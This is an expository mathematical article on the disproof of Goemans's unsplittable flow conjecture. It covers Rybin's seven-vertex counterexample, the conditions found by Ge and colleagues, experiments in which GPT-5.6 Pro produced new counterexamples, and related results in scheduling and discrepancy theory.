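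With one or two conflicts among three terminals, the graph has no cycle and the edge inequalities are enough, so the random rule works. Three conflicts form a triangle, the smallest odd cycle. The edge inequalities alone would then allow the point (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), whose coordinates sum to 3/2, although no admissible routing sends more than one shipment free. Every counterexample on Rybin's network satisfies the edge inequalities but violates the odd-cycle inequality.

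### Which prices are needed

In Rybin's example, only the three shortcuts have nonzero costs. Ge and colleagues prove that if some choice of costs makes a given fractional flow on this network a counterexample, then so does some choice with nonzero costs only on the shortcuts. A search for counterexamples on this network can therefore ignore all other choices of costs.

The conversion compares the cost of sending each terminal's whole shipment on the paid path with the cost on the free one. If the paid path costs more, the charge on the shortcut is the difference; otherwise it is zero. All other arcs become free.

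Moving a shipment from its free path to its paid path never makes an admissible routing inadmissible. Where the paid path was no more expensive, the planner could therefore already have moved the shipment there without raising the cost. The old prices produced a cost gap even when the shipment took the paid path, so removing the price difference between its two paths cannot close the gap.

The same theory explains why every shipment in Rybin's example can have the same cost, 30, which GPT-5.6 Pro did not explain. Suppose all three pairs conflict and each whole shipment costs K on its paid path. Every admissible routing then costs at least 2K, while the fractional flow costs K times 3 minus the sum of the free shares. The fractional flow therefore costs less than any admissible routing whenever the free shares add up to more than 1. If they add up to 1 or less, no choice of costs produces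 a gap, so equal costs work for a given flow whenever any costs do.

### Four inequalities

Each conflict gives one inequality. On s→u, the fractional load is a + b + d₃, and sending both t1 and t2 free puts d₁ + d₂ + d₃ on it. The demand d₃ cancels, so the two shipments conflict there when d₁ + d₂ exceeds a + b + D. They also share u→v, but its limit is less strict because its fractional load includes c. Terminals t1 and t3 can conflict only on u→v, and if t2 and t3 conflict anywhere, they conflict on v→w.

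Adding the condition on the free shares gives four inequalities, which Ge and colleagues prove are both necessary and sufficient. They hold exactly when some list of prices makes the flow a counterexample. Both sets of numbers in the table satisfy all four:

| Inequality | Demands 15, 10, 15; free flows 5, 4, 5 | Demands 9, 7, 9; free flows 2, 4, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| d₁ + d₂ > a + b + D | 25 > 24 | 16 > 15 |
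| d₁ + d₃ > a + b + c + D | 30 > 29 | 18 > 17 |
| d₂ + d₃ > b + c + D | 25 > 24 | 16 > 15 |
| a/d₁ + b/d₂ + c/d₃ > 1 | 16/15 > 1 | 64/63 > 1 |

The demands are 9, 7 and 9 units, and their shortcuts cost 7, 9 and 7 per unit, so sending any whole demand over its shortcut costs 63. The fractional flow sends 7, 3 and 7 units over the shortcuts, which costs 49 + 27 + 49 = 125. The cheapest admissible routing costs 126.

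If t1 and t3 have equal demands and equal free shares, the four inequalities reduce to the three that GPT-5.6 Pro gave.

### Which demands can work

Whether suitable free flows exist depends only on the demands. Let D, M and S be the largest, middle and smallest of the three demands. Ge and colleagues prove that S must belong to t2, the terminal that conflicts with t1 on s→u and with t3 on v→w.

To see why, suppose first that t2 has the middle demand. Then t1 and t3 have the smallest and largest demands, in either order, and the conflict between them requires a + b + c < D + S − D = S. The total free flow is smaller than every demand, so the free shares add up to less than 1. Now suppose t2 has the largest demand. The conflict between t1 and t3, together with the conflict between t2 and the terminal with the smallest demand, implies that the shares add up to less than 2 − D/M, which is at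 most 1.

With S at t2 and D at t1, the best free flows are close to

a = D − S, b = 2S − D, c = M − S.

At exactly these values all three pairs would just fit within the allowance, so the planner must reduce each flow by the same small percentage to create the conflicts. Before the reduction, the free shares add up to 4 − S/D − D/S − S/M. A counterexample therefore exists exactly when this is more than 1, or

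S/D + D/S + S/M < 3.

Ge and colleagues write the condition as M/D > ρ²/(3ρ − ρ² − 1), where ρ = S/D is between 1/2 and 1. This is equivalent to S/D + D/S + S/M < 3. For Rybin's demands, the left-hand side is 2/3 + 3/2 + 2/3, or about 2.83, so the condition holds.

The smallest demand, S, must be more than half the largest, D, but less than D. The two outer demands, D and M, must be closer together than that. When S/D is 2/3, as in Rybin's example, M must be more than 80% of D, and every other value of S/D requires M to be a larger share of D. Demands of 15, 10 and 13 can give a counterexample, but 15, 10 and 12 cannot, because 12 is exactly 80% of 15.

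The formula also limits the cost gap. The free shares add up to at most 4 − 2√2, or about 1.17. They approach this limit when the outer demands are equal and S is about 71% of D. Equal shipment costs give the largest relative gap, so on this network the cheapest admissible routing always costs less than 1.094 times as much as the fractional flow. In Rybin's example, it costs about 1.034 times as much.

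If the demands and free flows are all whole numbers, each conflict needs a margin of at least one unit. This lowers the largest possible sum of the shares to 4 − S/D − (D + 1)/S − S/M, which never exceeds 1 when D is 8 or less. When D is 9, the only counterexample has demands of 9, 7 and 9 and free flows of 2, 4 and 2, so it is the smallest whole-number counterexample on this network.

### Building any set of conflicts

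The conflicts in Rybin's network come from the positions of three terminals along one backbone. Afrasyab had shown in the July 2026 paper that load limits can also enforce far more complicated restrictions. For any finite list of forbidden combinations of terminals, each with at least two members, Afrasyab's theorem gives an acyclic network in which every terminal on the list has exactly one free path. Some admissible routing sends a given group of these terminals, and no others, along their free paths exactly when the group contains no forbidden combination.

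The construction adds an auxiliary terminal for each forbidden combination. Suppose t1 and t2 must not both go free, and every demand is 1:

- t1 has a free path s→p₁→r₁→t1 and a paid arc s→t1.
- t2 has a free path s→p₂→r₂→t2 and a paid arc s→t2.
- The auxiliary terminal h has two free paths, s→p₁→r₁→h and s→p₂→r₂→h.

The fractional flow sends a quarter of t₁'s shipment and a quarter of t₂'s shipment along their free paths, and half of h's shipment along each of h's paths. The arcs p₁→r₁ and p₂→r₂ therefore each carry 0.75 and have a limit of 1.75.

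| Terminals on free paths, besides h | Path for h | Load on p₁→r₁ | Load on p₂→r₂ | Admissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | through p₁ | 1 | 0 | yes |
| t1 | through p₂ | 1 | 1 | yes |
| t2 | through p₁ | 1 | 1 | yes |
| t1 and t2 | through p₁ | 2 | 1 | no |
| t1 and t2 | through p₂ | 1 | 2 | no |

To forbid a combination of three, the construction gives h three possible paths and sends a third of its flow along each. Each of the three arcs carries 7/12 and has a limit of 19/12. Any two of the terminals can go free, because h can use the third terminal's arc. If all three go free, h has to share an arc and raises that arc's load to 2, which is above the limit.

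A terminal that belongs to several forbidden combinations has a longer free path, with one reserved arc for each combination. Extra arcs from the source, each with a positive cost, let auxiliary shipments join the path partway along. The resulting hybrid paths cannot bypass the restriction, because an auxiliary shipment always crosses an arc reserved for its own combination just before it leaves the path, however it got there. Other terminals can use the extra arcs too, but then their paths are no longer free.

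The number of vertices and arcs grows only linearly with the number of terminals plus the total length of the list. The forbidden pairs can form any graph, and the most listed terminals that can go free at once is the size of that graph's largest stable set. Chudnovsky and colleagues note that finding this size is NP-hard.

None of these networks is itself a counterexample to Goemans's conjecture, because all demands in the construction equal 1 and the conjecture holds for equal demands.

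### Longer odd cycles

Afrasyab also used unequal demands to turn the odd-cycle inequality into a cost gap. In this family, 2k + 1 terminals form a ring and each conflicts with its two neighbours, so at most k of them can be routed at zero cost. The fractional flow, however, routes slightly more than k/(2k + 1) of each terminal's demand at zero cost.

In the 31-vertex network that Afrasyab checked by computer, k is 2. Five terminals in the ring each have a demand of 17/20, and five auxiliary terminals each have a demand of 1. Each terminal in the ring has a free share of 41/102, so the five shares add up to 205/102, just above the limit of 2.

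This does cause a cost gap, but only when the allowance is smaller than Goemans's. With an allowance of 7/12 D, the cheapest unsplittable flow costs 1/102 more than the fractional flow. Once the allowance reaches 79/120 D (about 0.66 D), some unsplittable flow costs less than the fractional one. For longer cycles, this threshold is lower and approaches D/2. Rybin's network, by contrast, has a gap at D itself, so Afrasyab calls the family "not a stronger refutation".

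The gap in the ring disappears because cheaper paths become available to the auxiliary shipments. In the fractional flow, these shipments incur a cost to join or leave the zero-cost paths of the terminals in the ring. Each could follow one of those paths from the source at zero cost, but it would cross a connecting arc that carries only 41/120, and a whole auxiliary shipment exceeds that load by 79/120. Once the allowance is at least 79/120, all five auxiliary shipments can use zero-cost paths while the five terminals in the ring are served by the paths that have a cost. The total cost is then 5, compared with about 8.87 for the fractional flow.

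Neighbours in the ring still conflict at an allowance of D, so an odd cycle of conflicts alone is not enough for a counterexample. Rybin's network has no auxiliary terminals, and each conflict comes directly from the two shipments whose free paths meet.

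## Why the counterexample was hard to find, and what the model did with a theory

Rybin's network is small enough to check by hand, yet for 26 years nobody found it or any other counterexample. Ge and colleagues attribute the delay mainly to the size of the search. But their figures are for a harder search than was necessary, and one of their own experiments suggests that counterexamples are not especially rare.

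### Counting the possibilities

Seven labelled vertices allow 7 × 6 = 42 arcs, since an arc can run either way between any two of them. That gives 2⁴² possible networks, about 4.4 trillion. Goemans's conjecture concerns only acyclic networks, whose vertices can be listed in an order that makes every arc point forward. With that order fixed, 21 possible arcs remain, which give 2²¹ networks, about 2.1 million. A computer can list that many in seconds, though Ge and colleagues regard enumerating networks as impractical without some further way to narrow the choice. Most of the computing time goes into trying out demands, flows and prices on each network.

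To measure that part, Ge and colleagues fix Rybin's network and ask what share of the remaining choices gives a counterexample. They scale all amounts so that the largest demand is 1, which leaves the other two between 0 and 1. The three demands can be assigned to the terminals in six ways. Each terminal's free path carries between 0 and that terminal's full demand. Only the shortcuts have prices, and only the ratios of those prices matter, so the researchers scale the prices to make the total cost 1 when all three shipments go entirely along their paid paths.

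Together these choices form a region, and counterexamples fill about 8.44 × 10⁻⁷ of its volume. A point picked at random from the region therefore has about a 1 in 1.2 million chance of being a counterexample.

However, a search doesn't have to pick the prices at random. GPT-5.6 Pro's first-round tests had already used a linear program to choose them. Without the prices, the same calculation gives a share of about 1 in 2,500.

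Setting the demands in Rybin's ratio of 3 : 2 : 3 improves the odds again, so that one in 108 of all possible flows is a counterexample. Restricting the flows to whole numbers makes the search finite. With demands of 15, 10 and 15, there are 16 × 11 × 16 = 2,816 ways to choose such flows on the free paths. Four of them are counterexamples, namely Rybin's own choice of (5, 4, 5) along with (6, 3, 5), (5, 3, 6) and (4, 5, 4).

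Someone who knew the network but not the demands could try every whole-number demand up to 9 with every whole-number flow. There are 157,464 combinations, each with eight routings to check. Only one, with demands of 9, 7 and 9, is a counterexample, and a program would find it almost immediately. So the figure of 1 in 1.2 million greatly overstates the difficulty once the network is known.

The success rate of 1 in 2,500 helps explain why GPT-5.6 Pro's first round failed. Even if all 7,626 tests had used Rybin's network with random demands and flows, only about three would have succeeded.

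### A search within reach

Someone who didn't know the network in advance could still have tried every network with a source, three junctions and three terminals in which one arc enters each junction and two enter each terminal. Every terminal then has exactly two paths from the source. The junctions can be connected in 6 ways and each terminal in 6, which gives 6⁴ = 1,296 networks, including Rybin's. Combined with the 157,464 choices of demands and flows, that makes about 204 million cases, which an ordinary computer could easily check.

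Choosing exactly these limits takes some hindsight. But graph theorists often test a conjecture by generating all graphs up to a given size, and three terminals with two paths each is an obvious place to start once two terminals have yielded no counterexample.

Some counterexamples take a long time to find because they are large. University of Virginia's *Mathematicians Outperform AI in Solving a Combinatorics Problem* (2026) describes the disproof of the Merzon–Smirnov conjecture, a ten-year-old claim about certain polynomials. After AI-driven approaches had failed, Leonid Petrov, David Anderson and Greta Panova found the first counterexample at size 17, just beyond the range of earlier exhaustive searches. They needed both better computation and new theory to find it. No comparable obstacle stood in the way of a search for Rybin's network.

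### Belief, effort and unlucky examples

A more likely explanation is that few people were looking for a counterexample. Swamy and colleagues report "extensive work" on the conjecture with only limited progress, and the work they list consists of proofs for special cases and related problems. Each proof of a new special case also made the general conjecture look more plausible.

The published record may exaggerate this, because a failed search for a counterexample rarely leads to a paper. Others may have tried without reporting it, and nobody would know about Rybin's own earlier attempts if the last one had failed too.

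Experts on the unit distance problem had also mostly looked for a proof. According to Scientific American, even the few who looked for a counterexample were unlikely to pursue such a tedious construction without some hint that it would succeed. Tedium is a weaker explanation for the flow conjecture, because searching through small networks would have been a modest programming job compared with the high-dimensional unit distance construction.

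Neither problem comes with any hint. The examples a person would naturally sketch first all satisfy Goemans's conjecture. Equal demands never give a counterexample, and neither do demands such as 1, 2 and 4, where each divides the next. On Rybin's network, the smallest whole-number demands that give a counterexample are 3, 2 and 3, and they require fractional amounts on some of the paths. If those amounts must also be whole numbers, the demands must be at least 9. Even then the cost gap is 1 in 125, so a slightly wrong flow shows no gap.

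Making shipments conflict by having them share an arc was probably not the missing idea either. Afrasyab calls this a familiar way to model conflicts and says it may be folklore, meaning that specialists know it but nobody has published it. The hard part is excluding hybrid paths, which had also made GPT-5.6 Pro's early designs fail.

Besides the size of the search, Ge and colleagues point to the persistence it required. They think a person could have found a counterexample by starting from small trees and adding shortcuts, but only with confidence in a method that nobody knew would work. Most researchers would have had good reason to stop after failing on a few trees. A model can keep going through hours of failures with little burden on its user, which Ge and colleagues consider hard for people to match. Persistence seems a better explanation than the volume calculation, though Rybin's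 earlier attempts with o1 and o3 show that having a model search was not enough.

### Six new examples in 25 minutes

Ge and colleagues then gave their theory to GPT-5.6 Pro, to find out what the model could do with it. In the first experiment they supplied the results on Rybin's network, including the four inequalities that decide whether a flow is a counterexample. The prompt asked for several new whole-number examples on the same network, none of them a multiple of Rybin's, with prices and a complete check. After about 25 minutes the model returned six:

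| Demands of t1, t2, t3 | Flows on free paths | Prices of shortcuts | Fractional cost | Cheapest admissible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 7, 9 | 2, 4, 2 | 7, 9, 7 | 125 | 126 |
| 10, 7, 10 | 3, 3, 3 | 5, 7, 5 | 98 | 99 |
| 10, 8, 10 | 2, 5, 2 | 4, 5, 4 | 79 | 80 |
| 16, 12, 16 | 4, 7, 4 | 3, 4, 3 | 92 | 96 |
| 15, 12, 16 | 3, 7, 4 | 3, 4, 3 | 92 | 93 |
| 17, 12, 18 | 5, 5, 6 | 2, 3, 2 | 69 | 70 |

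The fourth has a larger relative gap (4.3%) than Rybin's example (3.4%). The last two show that the outer demands need not be equal.

The model used one rule for all six. The free flow to t1 is t1's demand minus t2's, and the free flow to t3 is t3's demand minus t2's. The free flow to t2 is twice its demand, minus D, minus 1. For example, demands of 16, 12 and 16 give free flows of 4, 7 and 4. Under this rule, each pair of shipments conflicts by exactly one unit, and the only remaining step is to find three whole-number demands for which the free shares add up to more than 1.

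Ge and colleagues point out that their note did not state this rule. But it did contain a very similar one, with the same three expressions without the "minus 1" and an instruction to shrink all three by a small percentage. Subtracting 1 from a single flow instead is a neat way to keep the numbers whole, but it is a short step from the note, and a simple program could have found the same examples by enumeration.

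### Asking for a different network

The second experiment was harder. The prompt required a counterexample on a "genuinely different" network, one that could not be obtained from Rybin's by relabelling vertices, subdividing arcs or adding arcs that do nothing. After about 75 minutes, GPT-5.6 Pro returned a network with four terminals, in which the fractional flow costs 125 and the cheapest admissible routing costs 126.

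This network satisfied the prompt as worded, since every arc carried flow and the example failed if any terminal was missing. But it still contained Rybin's network. Deleting one terminal and then a junction that only passed flow along recovers the original seven vertices.

Ge and colleagues opened a new conversation and closed this loophole. They now forbade any network that yields Rybin's when one deletes vertices or arcs and then removes junctions with one arc in and one arc out. After about 50 minutes the model returned a network with nine vertices. Its backbone is s→u→v→w→x, and all the arcs that do not appear in the price column are free:

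| Terminal | Demand | Free path leaves the backbone at | Shortcut starts at | Price of shortcut | Free flow | Paid flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | 13 | w | u | 60 | 3 | 10 |
| t2 | 12 | v | u | 65 | 11 | 1 |
| t3 | 10 | x | s | 78 | 7 | 3 |
| t4 | 13 | x | v | 60 | 2 | 11 |

Each shipment has a zero-cost path and a path that costs 780 if the whole shipment takes it. The shipment for t4 cannot take its zero-cost path if the shipment for t1 or t3 does. Any two of the shipments for t1, t2 and t3 can take their zero-cost paths together, but all three would put 35 units of adjustable load on u→v, where the limit leaves room for 34. So at most two of the four shipments can take zero-cost paths, and every admissible routing costs at least 2 × 780 = 1,560. The fractional flow costs 1,559 because the fractions of the shipments it sends along zero-cost paths add up to 1561/780, just over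 2.

Rybin's example depends on three shipments that all conflict with one another. This example has no such triple, and its gap comes from a limit on four shipments at once, which is a new way to break the conjecture.

The network is less new than the mechanism. The model proved that its network obeys the prompt by counting the arcs that leave the source. Its source has two and Rybin's has three, and none of the forbidden operations can increase the number. But the prompt did not mention merging, and deleting t2 and merging s with u leaves exactly Rybin's network. t2 is still essential, because t1, t3 and t4 alone would not give a counterexample with the numbers in the table.

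Repeating the stricter experiment in another new conversation produced a network with twelve vertices and five terminals. Again, at most two shipments can travel at zero cost, and the costs are in the ratio 71 to 72. This network also reduces to Rybin's if merging with the source is allowed.

### The same request without the theory

To see how much the theory helped, Ge and colleagues repeated the stricter request but supplied only the problem statement and Rybin's counterexample. The model returned Rybin's network with one extra vertex, q, and replaced the arcs from s to t1 and t2 with an arc from s to q and arcs from q to t1 and t2. The demands, flows, prices and costs of 58 and 60 were the same as Rybin's.

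This network passed the test in the prompt because, like the nine-vertex network, it has only two arcs leaving the source. Ge and colleagues discount it because merging s with q gives back Rybin's network exactly. By that standard, their own nine-vertex network is also partly a copy. The more important difference is that the model reused every number in the run without the theory, but found new demands, new flows and a new kind of limit in the runs with it.

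The comparison suggests that the theory helped, but it does not isolate the theory's effect. Only the prompt without the theory told the model to think for at most 75 minutes and to rely on the supplied material alone. The other prompts also suggested looking for a different kind of obstruction. Ge and colleagues mention "basic-setting searches" in the plural but document only one, so chance could account for some of the difference.

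### Counterexamples from 94 trees

In the last experiment, the network no longer had to differ from Rybin's. The model had to fix a tree, then add one shortcut for each terminal, and then choose the numbers. The goal was to cover as many trees as possible, each with three to five terminals and at most twelve vertices.

GPT-5.6 Pro listed 10,045 combinations of a tree and starting points for the shortcuts. It then sorted them into 572 groups, putting together those in which the same sets of terminals compete for the shared arcs, since demands and flows that work for one member of a group work for all. The model searched each group for demands and flows that give a counterexample, and found them in 326 groups. The run took about 62 minutes.

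| Terminals | Combinations listed | With a counterexample | Groups listed | With a counterexample | Tree shapes with a counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 44 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 782 | 212 | 39 | 19 | 24 |
| 5 | 9,219 | 2,317 | 528 | 306 | 67 |
| Total | 10,045 | 2,535 | 572 | 326 | 94 |

A separate program rebuilt all 2,535 networks, checked nearly 1.2 million load limits in exact arithmetic, and found no errors. The list of combinations is complete within the stated limits, but the search for numbers was not exhaustive, so more of the combinations may work.

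With three terminals, the only successful group is the one that contains Rybin's network. Four or five terminals give many more possibilities, and overall a quarter of the combinations broke the conjecture, so rarity probably doesn't explain why counterexamples were hard to find. Someone who had built networks this way before 2026 and let a program choose the numbers would have had a good chance of finding one. Ge and colleagues similarly suggest that a person using their method could have found a counterexample fairly quickly.

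But the method came from the known counterexample, since both the first tree and the rule that every shortcut leads straight into a terminal match Rybin's network. Before July 2026, there would have been no reason to choose this design over the many others, including the gadgets that GPT-5.6 Pro tried first.

The evidence about the model is also limited to six conversations with GPT-5.6 Pro, all of which ended in a valid counterexample. Ge and colleagues do not say whether any other runs failed. In every conversation, the model also had the information that the conjecture was false and a network that refuted it. A fairer test of the theory would describe the method of trees and shortcuts without revealing that it works. Giving the same note to an older model such as o3 would help show how much of the success came from the theory and how much from the newer model.

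## What the counterexample changes in the theory of unsplittable flow

Rybin's network refuted Goemans's cost conjecture and the equivalent claim that every fractional flow on an acyclic network is a weighted average of admissible routings. It also refuted Morell and Skutella's stronger conjecture that some routing always keeps both increases and decreases in load within set limits without raising the cost.

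The July counterexample did not disprove the two-sided conjecture without costs, but Bérczi, Liu and colleagues (2026) disproved it in August with a different network, in *Weighted Equitability and Matroid-Constrained Discrepancy*. The 1999 theorem and the proved special cases still hold.

The table shows what was known in December 2026 for a fractional flow x on an acyclic network with one source. Each row is the claim that some unsplittable flow meets the condition in the first column.

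| Condition on the unsplittable flow | Networks or demands | Status |
|---|---|---|
| At most D above x on every arc | all | proved |
| At most D below x on every arc | all | proved |
| At most D above x, at no higher cost | all | false |
| Within D of x in both directions | all | false |
| Within D of x in both directions | planar networks | proved |
| Within D of x in both directions, at no higher cost | planar networks | false |
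| Within D of x in both directions, at no higher cost | series-parallel networks | proved |
| Within D of x in both directions, at no higher cost | demands that divide one another | proved |
| Within 2D of x in both directions, at no higher cost | planar networks | proved |
| Within 2D of x in both directions | all | open |
| At most some fixed multiple of D above x, at no higher cost | all | open |

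### Planar networks are no exception

Rybin's network is planar. If one ignores directions and replaces each terminal and its two arcs with a single link, the network becomes K₄, the complete graph on four vertices, in which every two vertices are linked.

The cost conjecture therefore fails for planar acyclic networks too. As Afrasyab points out, this does not contradict either planar theorem, since one has no cost condition and the other allows 2D. So on planar networks, an allowance of D in both directions is always enough if cost doesn't matter, but not always if the cost must not rise.

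Rybin's network contains K₄, which is also excluded from series-parallel networks of two-way links. Alemán Espinosa and Schlomberg describe these networks as those with no K₄ minor, which means that they cannot be turned into K₄ by deleting vertices or links and merging neighbouring vertices.

The series-parallel theorem and the counterexample leave open whether an allowance of D preserves cost for all directed networks without a K₄ minor. The theorem does not cover all of these networks because it takes the directions of arcs into account. For example, the four-vertex network from the 1999 paper has only five links, one too few for K₄, but it is not series-parallel as a directed network.

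### How much more than D is needed?

If an allowance of D is too small, the next question is how large λ must be for an allowance of λD to always preserve cost. Afrasyab defines the cost-preserving threshold of a single example as the smallest λ for which some unsplittable flow within that allowance costs no more than the fractional one. The general answer is the least upper bound of these thresholds over all examples.

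For Rybin's example the threshold is 16/15, since an allowance of 16 admits all three pairs of free shipments. The fractional flow then also becomes a weighted average of routings that stay within the allowance:

| Weight | Shipments on free paths |
|---|---|
| 1/15 | t1 and t2 |
| 4/15 | t1 |
| 5/15 | t2 |
| 5/15 | t3 |

Only the first routing needs the extra unit, and it makes up just a fifteenth of the average.

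Other numbers on the same network need a larger allowance. The smallest whole-number example, with demands of 9, 7 and 9, also has conflicts with a margin of one unit, but one unit is now a ninth of D, so its threshold is 10/9. To find how large the threshold can get, we can replace D with λD in the four inequalities that Ge and colleagues proved for an allowance of D. Their argument still holds for every λ of at least 1, because a larger allowance can only remove conflicts.

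Suppose the outer demands are both 1, the middle demand is β, and the free flows are r, b and r. The conditions for a counterexample become

- 1 + β > r + b + λ, so that t2 conflicts with both t1 and t3,
- 2 > 2r + b + λ, so that t1 and t3 conflict,
- 2r + b/β > 1, so that the free shares add up to more than 1.

For a given β and λ, the free shares add up to the most when r and b come as close as possible to making the first two conditions equalities. That happens near r = 1 − β and b = 2β − λ, where the sum of the shares is close to

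4 − 2β − λ/β.

The best choice of β is √(λ/2), which makes this 4 − 2√(2λ). It is greater than 1, and counterexamples on this network therefore exist, exactly when λ is less than 9/8.

Unequal outer demands don't raise the limit. If the demands are d₁, d₂ and d₃, the shares add up to less than 4 − d₂/d₁ − d₂/d₃ − λD/d₂. This bound grows with d₁ and d₃, so it is largest when both equal D.

At the limit itself, β is 3/4, r is 1/4 and b is 3/8. With outer demands of 1,600, this means demands of 1,600, 1,200 and 1,600 and free flows of 400, 600 and 400. The free shares then add up to exactly 1, which is not quite enough. Raising the middle flow to 601 gives a valid counterexample:

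| Arc | Fractional load | Shipments on free paths | Unsplittable load | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s→u | 2,601 | t1 and t2 | 4,400 | 1,799 |
| u→v | 1,401 | t1 and t3 | 3,200 | 1,799 |
| v→w | 1,001 | t2 and t3 | 2,800 | 1,799 |

For any allowance of at least 1,600 but less than 1,799, at most one shipment can travel free. If the shortcuts cost 3, 4 and 3 per unit, each whole shipment costs 4,800 on its paid path, so the cheapest routing costs 9,600. The fractional flow costs less, at 3 × 1,200 + 4 × 599 + 3 × 1,200 = 9,596. The threshold of 1,799 is about 1.1244 times 1,600, just below a ratio of 9/8.

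The gap in cost is tiny here, only 4 in 9,596. On this network there is a trade-off between how much allowance a counterexample survives and how much money it costs. The largest possible ratio of the two costs approaches 2/(2√(2λ) − 1):

| Allowance | Largest extra cost on Rybin's network |
|---|---|
| D | 9.4% |
| 1.05D | 5.4% |
| 1.1D | 1.7% |
| 1.125D | none |

No published counterexample appears to have a threshold above 9/8. The nine-vertex network that GPT-5.6 Pro later found for Ge and colleagues has a threshold of 14/13 with the numbers it gave. Its earlier four-terminal network, with demands of 7, 9, 9 and 9, has a threshold of 10/9. GPT-5.6 Pro was not asked for a large threshold in either case, and better numbers or other networks may well give one.

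### No general upper bound

For planar networks, the least allowance lies between 9/8 D and 2D. For general networks, no one has yet proved that some fixed multiple of D is always enough. Rybin's network does not help prove this, since it only rules out multiples below 9/8.

The known bounds grow with the size of the network. Sending every shipment along its cheapest path never costs more than the fractional flow, but with k terminals the load on an arc can exceed the fractional flow there by close to kD.

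Another bound follows from a rounding theorem in the August paper. Suppose a planner must choose one option from each of several groups, starting from a fractional choice. If each option contributes to at most Δ totals, Bérczi and colleagues show that some whole choice costs no more than the fractional one and changes every total by at most 2Δ times the largest contribution. When the options are paths and the totals are arc loads, Δ is the number of arcs on the longest path, so an allowance of 2ΔD is always enough. This bound is useful when paths are short, however many terminals there are, but it is weak on Rybin's network, where it gives 8D.

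Similar gaps exist for networks of two-way links in which shipments have different sources, such as rings and outerplanar networks. Alemán Espinosa and Schlomberg report a gap for networks that stay planar after adding a link between the two ends of every shipment. The least allowance without costs for these networks is between 1.5D and 2D. All three classes have a fixed upper bound, but the single-source problem with costs still does not.

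### The two-sided conjecture without costs

The two-sided conjecture had been the most promising route to a fixed bound, because Swamy and colleagues had shown that it implies an allowance of 2D with costs. It fails even when costs are ignored, because on the network in the August paper every unsplittable flow either overloads some arc by more than D or leaves some arc more than D short.

The construction uses k copies of a gadget, where k is at least 4. With four copies, D is 32. Each gadget has three terminals, with demands of 32, 22 and 32, and each terminal can receive its shipment from the left or the right. Five central terminals, each with demand 32, can receive their shipments through either side of any gadget. The central terminals therefore have eight routes, and the fractional flow sends 20 units along each.

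Suppose some unsplittable flow stays within 32 of the fractional load on every arc. Two central shipments can't share a route, because they would put 64 units on an arc whose fractional load is 20. The five central shipments must therefore take five different routes through four gadgets, so some gadget has a central shipment on each side. Suppose its 22-unit shipment goes left; the other case is symmetric.

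1. If the 32-unit shipment for the terminal on the right also goes left, an arc with a fractional load of 53 carries 32 + 32 + 22 = 86 units. It must go right.
2. If the other 32-unit shipment goes left, an arc on the right with a fractional load of 33 is empty. So it must go right too.
3. An arc on the right with a fractional load of 63 now carries three shipments of 32, or 96 units.

Each of these three outcomes is off by 33, one more than D. With more gadgets, the unavoidable error grows, approaching 9/8 of D. This is the same limit as for costs on Rybin's network, but the constructions are quite different and nobody has shown a connection.

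The second step depends on an arc losing too much load, so the proof needs both the upper and the lower limit. It is therefore consistent with the 1999 theorem, which has only an upper limit, and with Morell and Skutella's theorem on lower limits. The network cannot be planar, because Traub and colleagues proved the two-sided conjecture for planar networks.

Bérczi and colleagues also used AI systems for this disproof: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 5. They report that AI found the counterexamples, which they then simplified. Unlike Rybin, they checked and rewrote the proofs themselves for a conventional paper.

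The reduction from costs to no costs still works with larger allowances. If, for some fixed C, an allowance of CD in both directions is always sufficient without costs, then 2CD is sufficient with costs. Bérczi and colleagues ask whether C can be 2, which would give 4D with costs. Since C is now known to be at least 9/8, this reduction cannot give a bound better than 9/4 D for general networks.

### Jobs that arrive in order

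The two-sided conjecture had mattered for Rohwedder's scheduling problem, in which jobs arrive over time and each can run only on certain machines. The planner starts with a fractional assignment, which may split jobs among machines, and wants to assign each job to a single machine so that, after each arrival, every machine's total work is close to its fractional total.

The August paper calls this assignment task the weighted carpooling problem. It is a special case of two-sided unsplittable flow, and the corresponding conjecture was that the error never has to exceed the length of the longest job. Bérczi and colleagues disprove this too. In one of their examples, with 13 machines, 24 jobs and a longest job of 43 units, every assignment has an error of at least 44 units at some point.

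The jobs in that example come in four blocks of six. All the blocks share one machine, and in each block the fractional assignment gives that machine 27 units from each of two jobs, or 54 in total. The limits on the other machines prevent it from taking both jobs whole, so it receives at most one job of 43 units and falls 11 units short. Across the four blocks it falls 44 units short. In larger examples the ratio of the error to the longest job approaches 1.1.

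Restrictions on which machines can run which jobs are essential to the counterexample. Liu and Reis (2026) proved in *Weighted Chairman Assignment* that if every job can run on every machine, the error can always be kept below the length of the longest job. With two machines, it need not exceed half that length. Their theorem extends a 1973 result by Robert Tijdeman for jobs of equal length. They also applied it to machines that close at different times, where a job can use a machine only if it arrives before the machine closes. Their algorithm there keeps the longest time between a job's arrival and its completion within three times the optimum.

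Liu and Reis conjectured that the same bound holds when a job takes longer on some machines than on others. Bérczi and colleagues report that Angus Muffatti disproved this in 2026 with the help of AI. So within a few months, AI-assisted counterexamples had refuted Goemans's conjecture and several related ones, all of which set the allowance at exactly one largest item.

The weaker versions, which allow an error of some fixed multiple of the largest demand, remain open. For scheduling, a weaker version would be nearly as useful as the original conjecture. An efficient method with an error of at most C times the longest job would bring the longest wait within a factor of 1 + 2C of the optimum, so C = 2 would give a factor of 5. The best known factor grows in proportion to √(log n), where n is the number of jobs.

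### The link to discrepancy theory

Discrepancy theory is the study of how evenly one can balance a collection of items. The connection with scheduling is easiest to see when the fractional assignment splits each job equally between two machines. Giving the whole job to one of them adds half its length to that machine's error and subtracts half from the other's. For each job, the planner therefore chooses a plus or minus sign for a list of numbers with only two nonzero entries, and wants every running total of these signed lists to stay small.

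This is a case of the prefix Beck–Fiala problem. Its input is a sequence of vectors, and the absolute values of each vector's entries add up to at most 1. The conjecture is that one can choose a sign for each vector so that no entry of any running total exceeds a fixed constant in absolute value. József Beck and Tibor Fiala proved a bound of 2 for the final total alone in 1981. For running totals, the best known bound is again proportional to √(log n).

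Nikhil Bansal, Lars Rohwedder and Ola Svensson showed that the scheduling conjecture with machine-dependent job lengths is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to the case with at most two nonzero entries per vector. A fixed two-sided allowance for unsplittable flow would settle this scheduling problem when each job has the same length on every machine that can run it.

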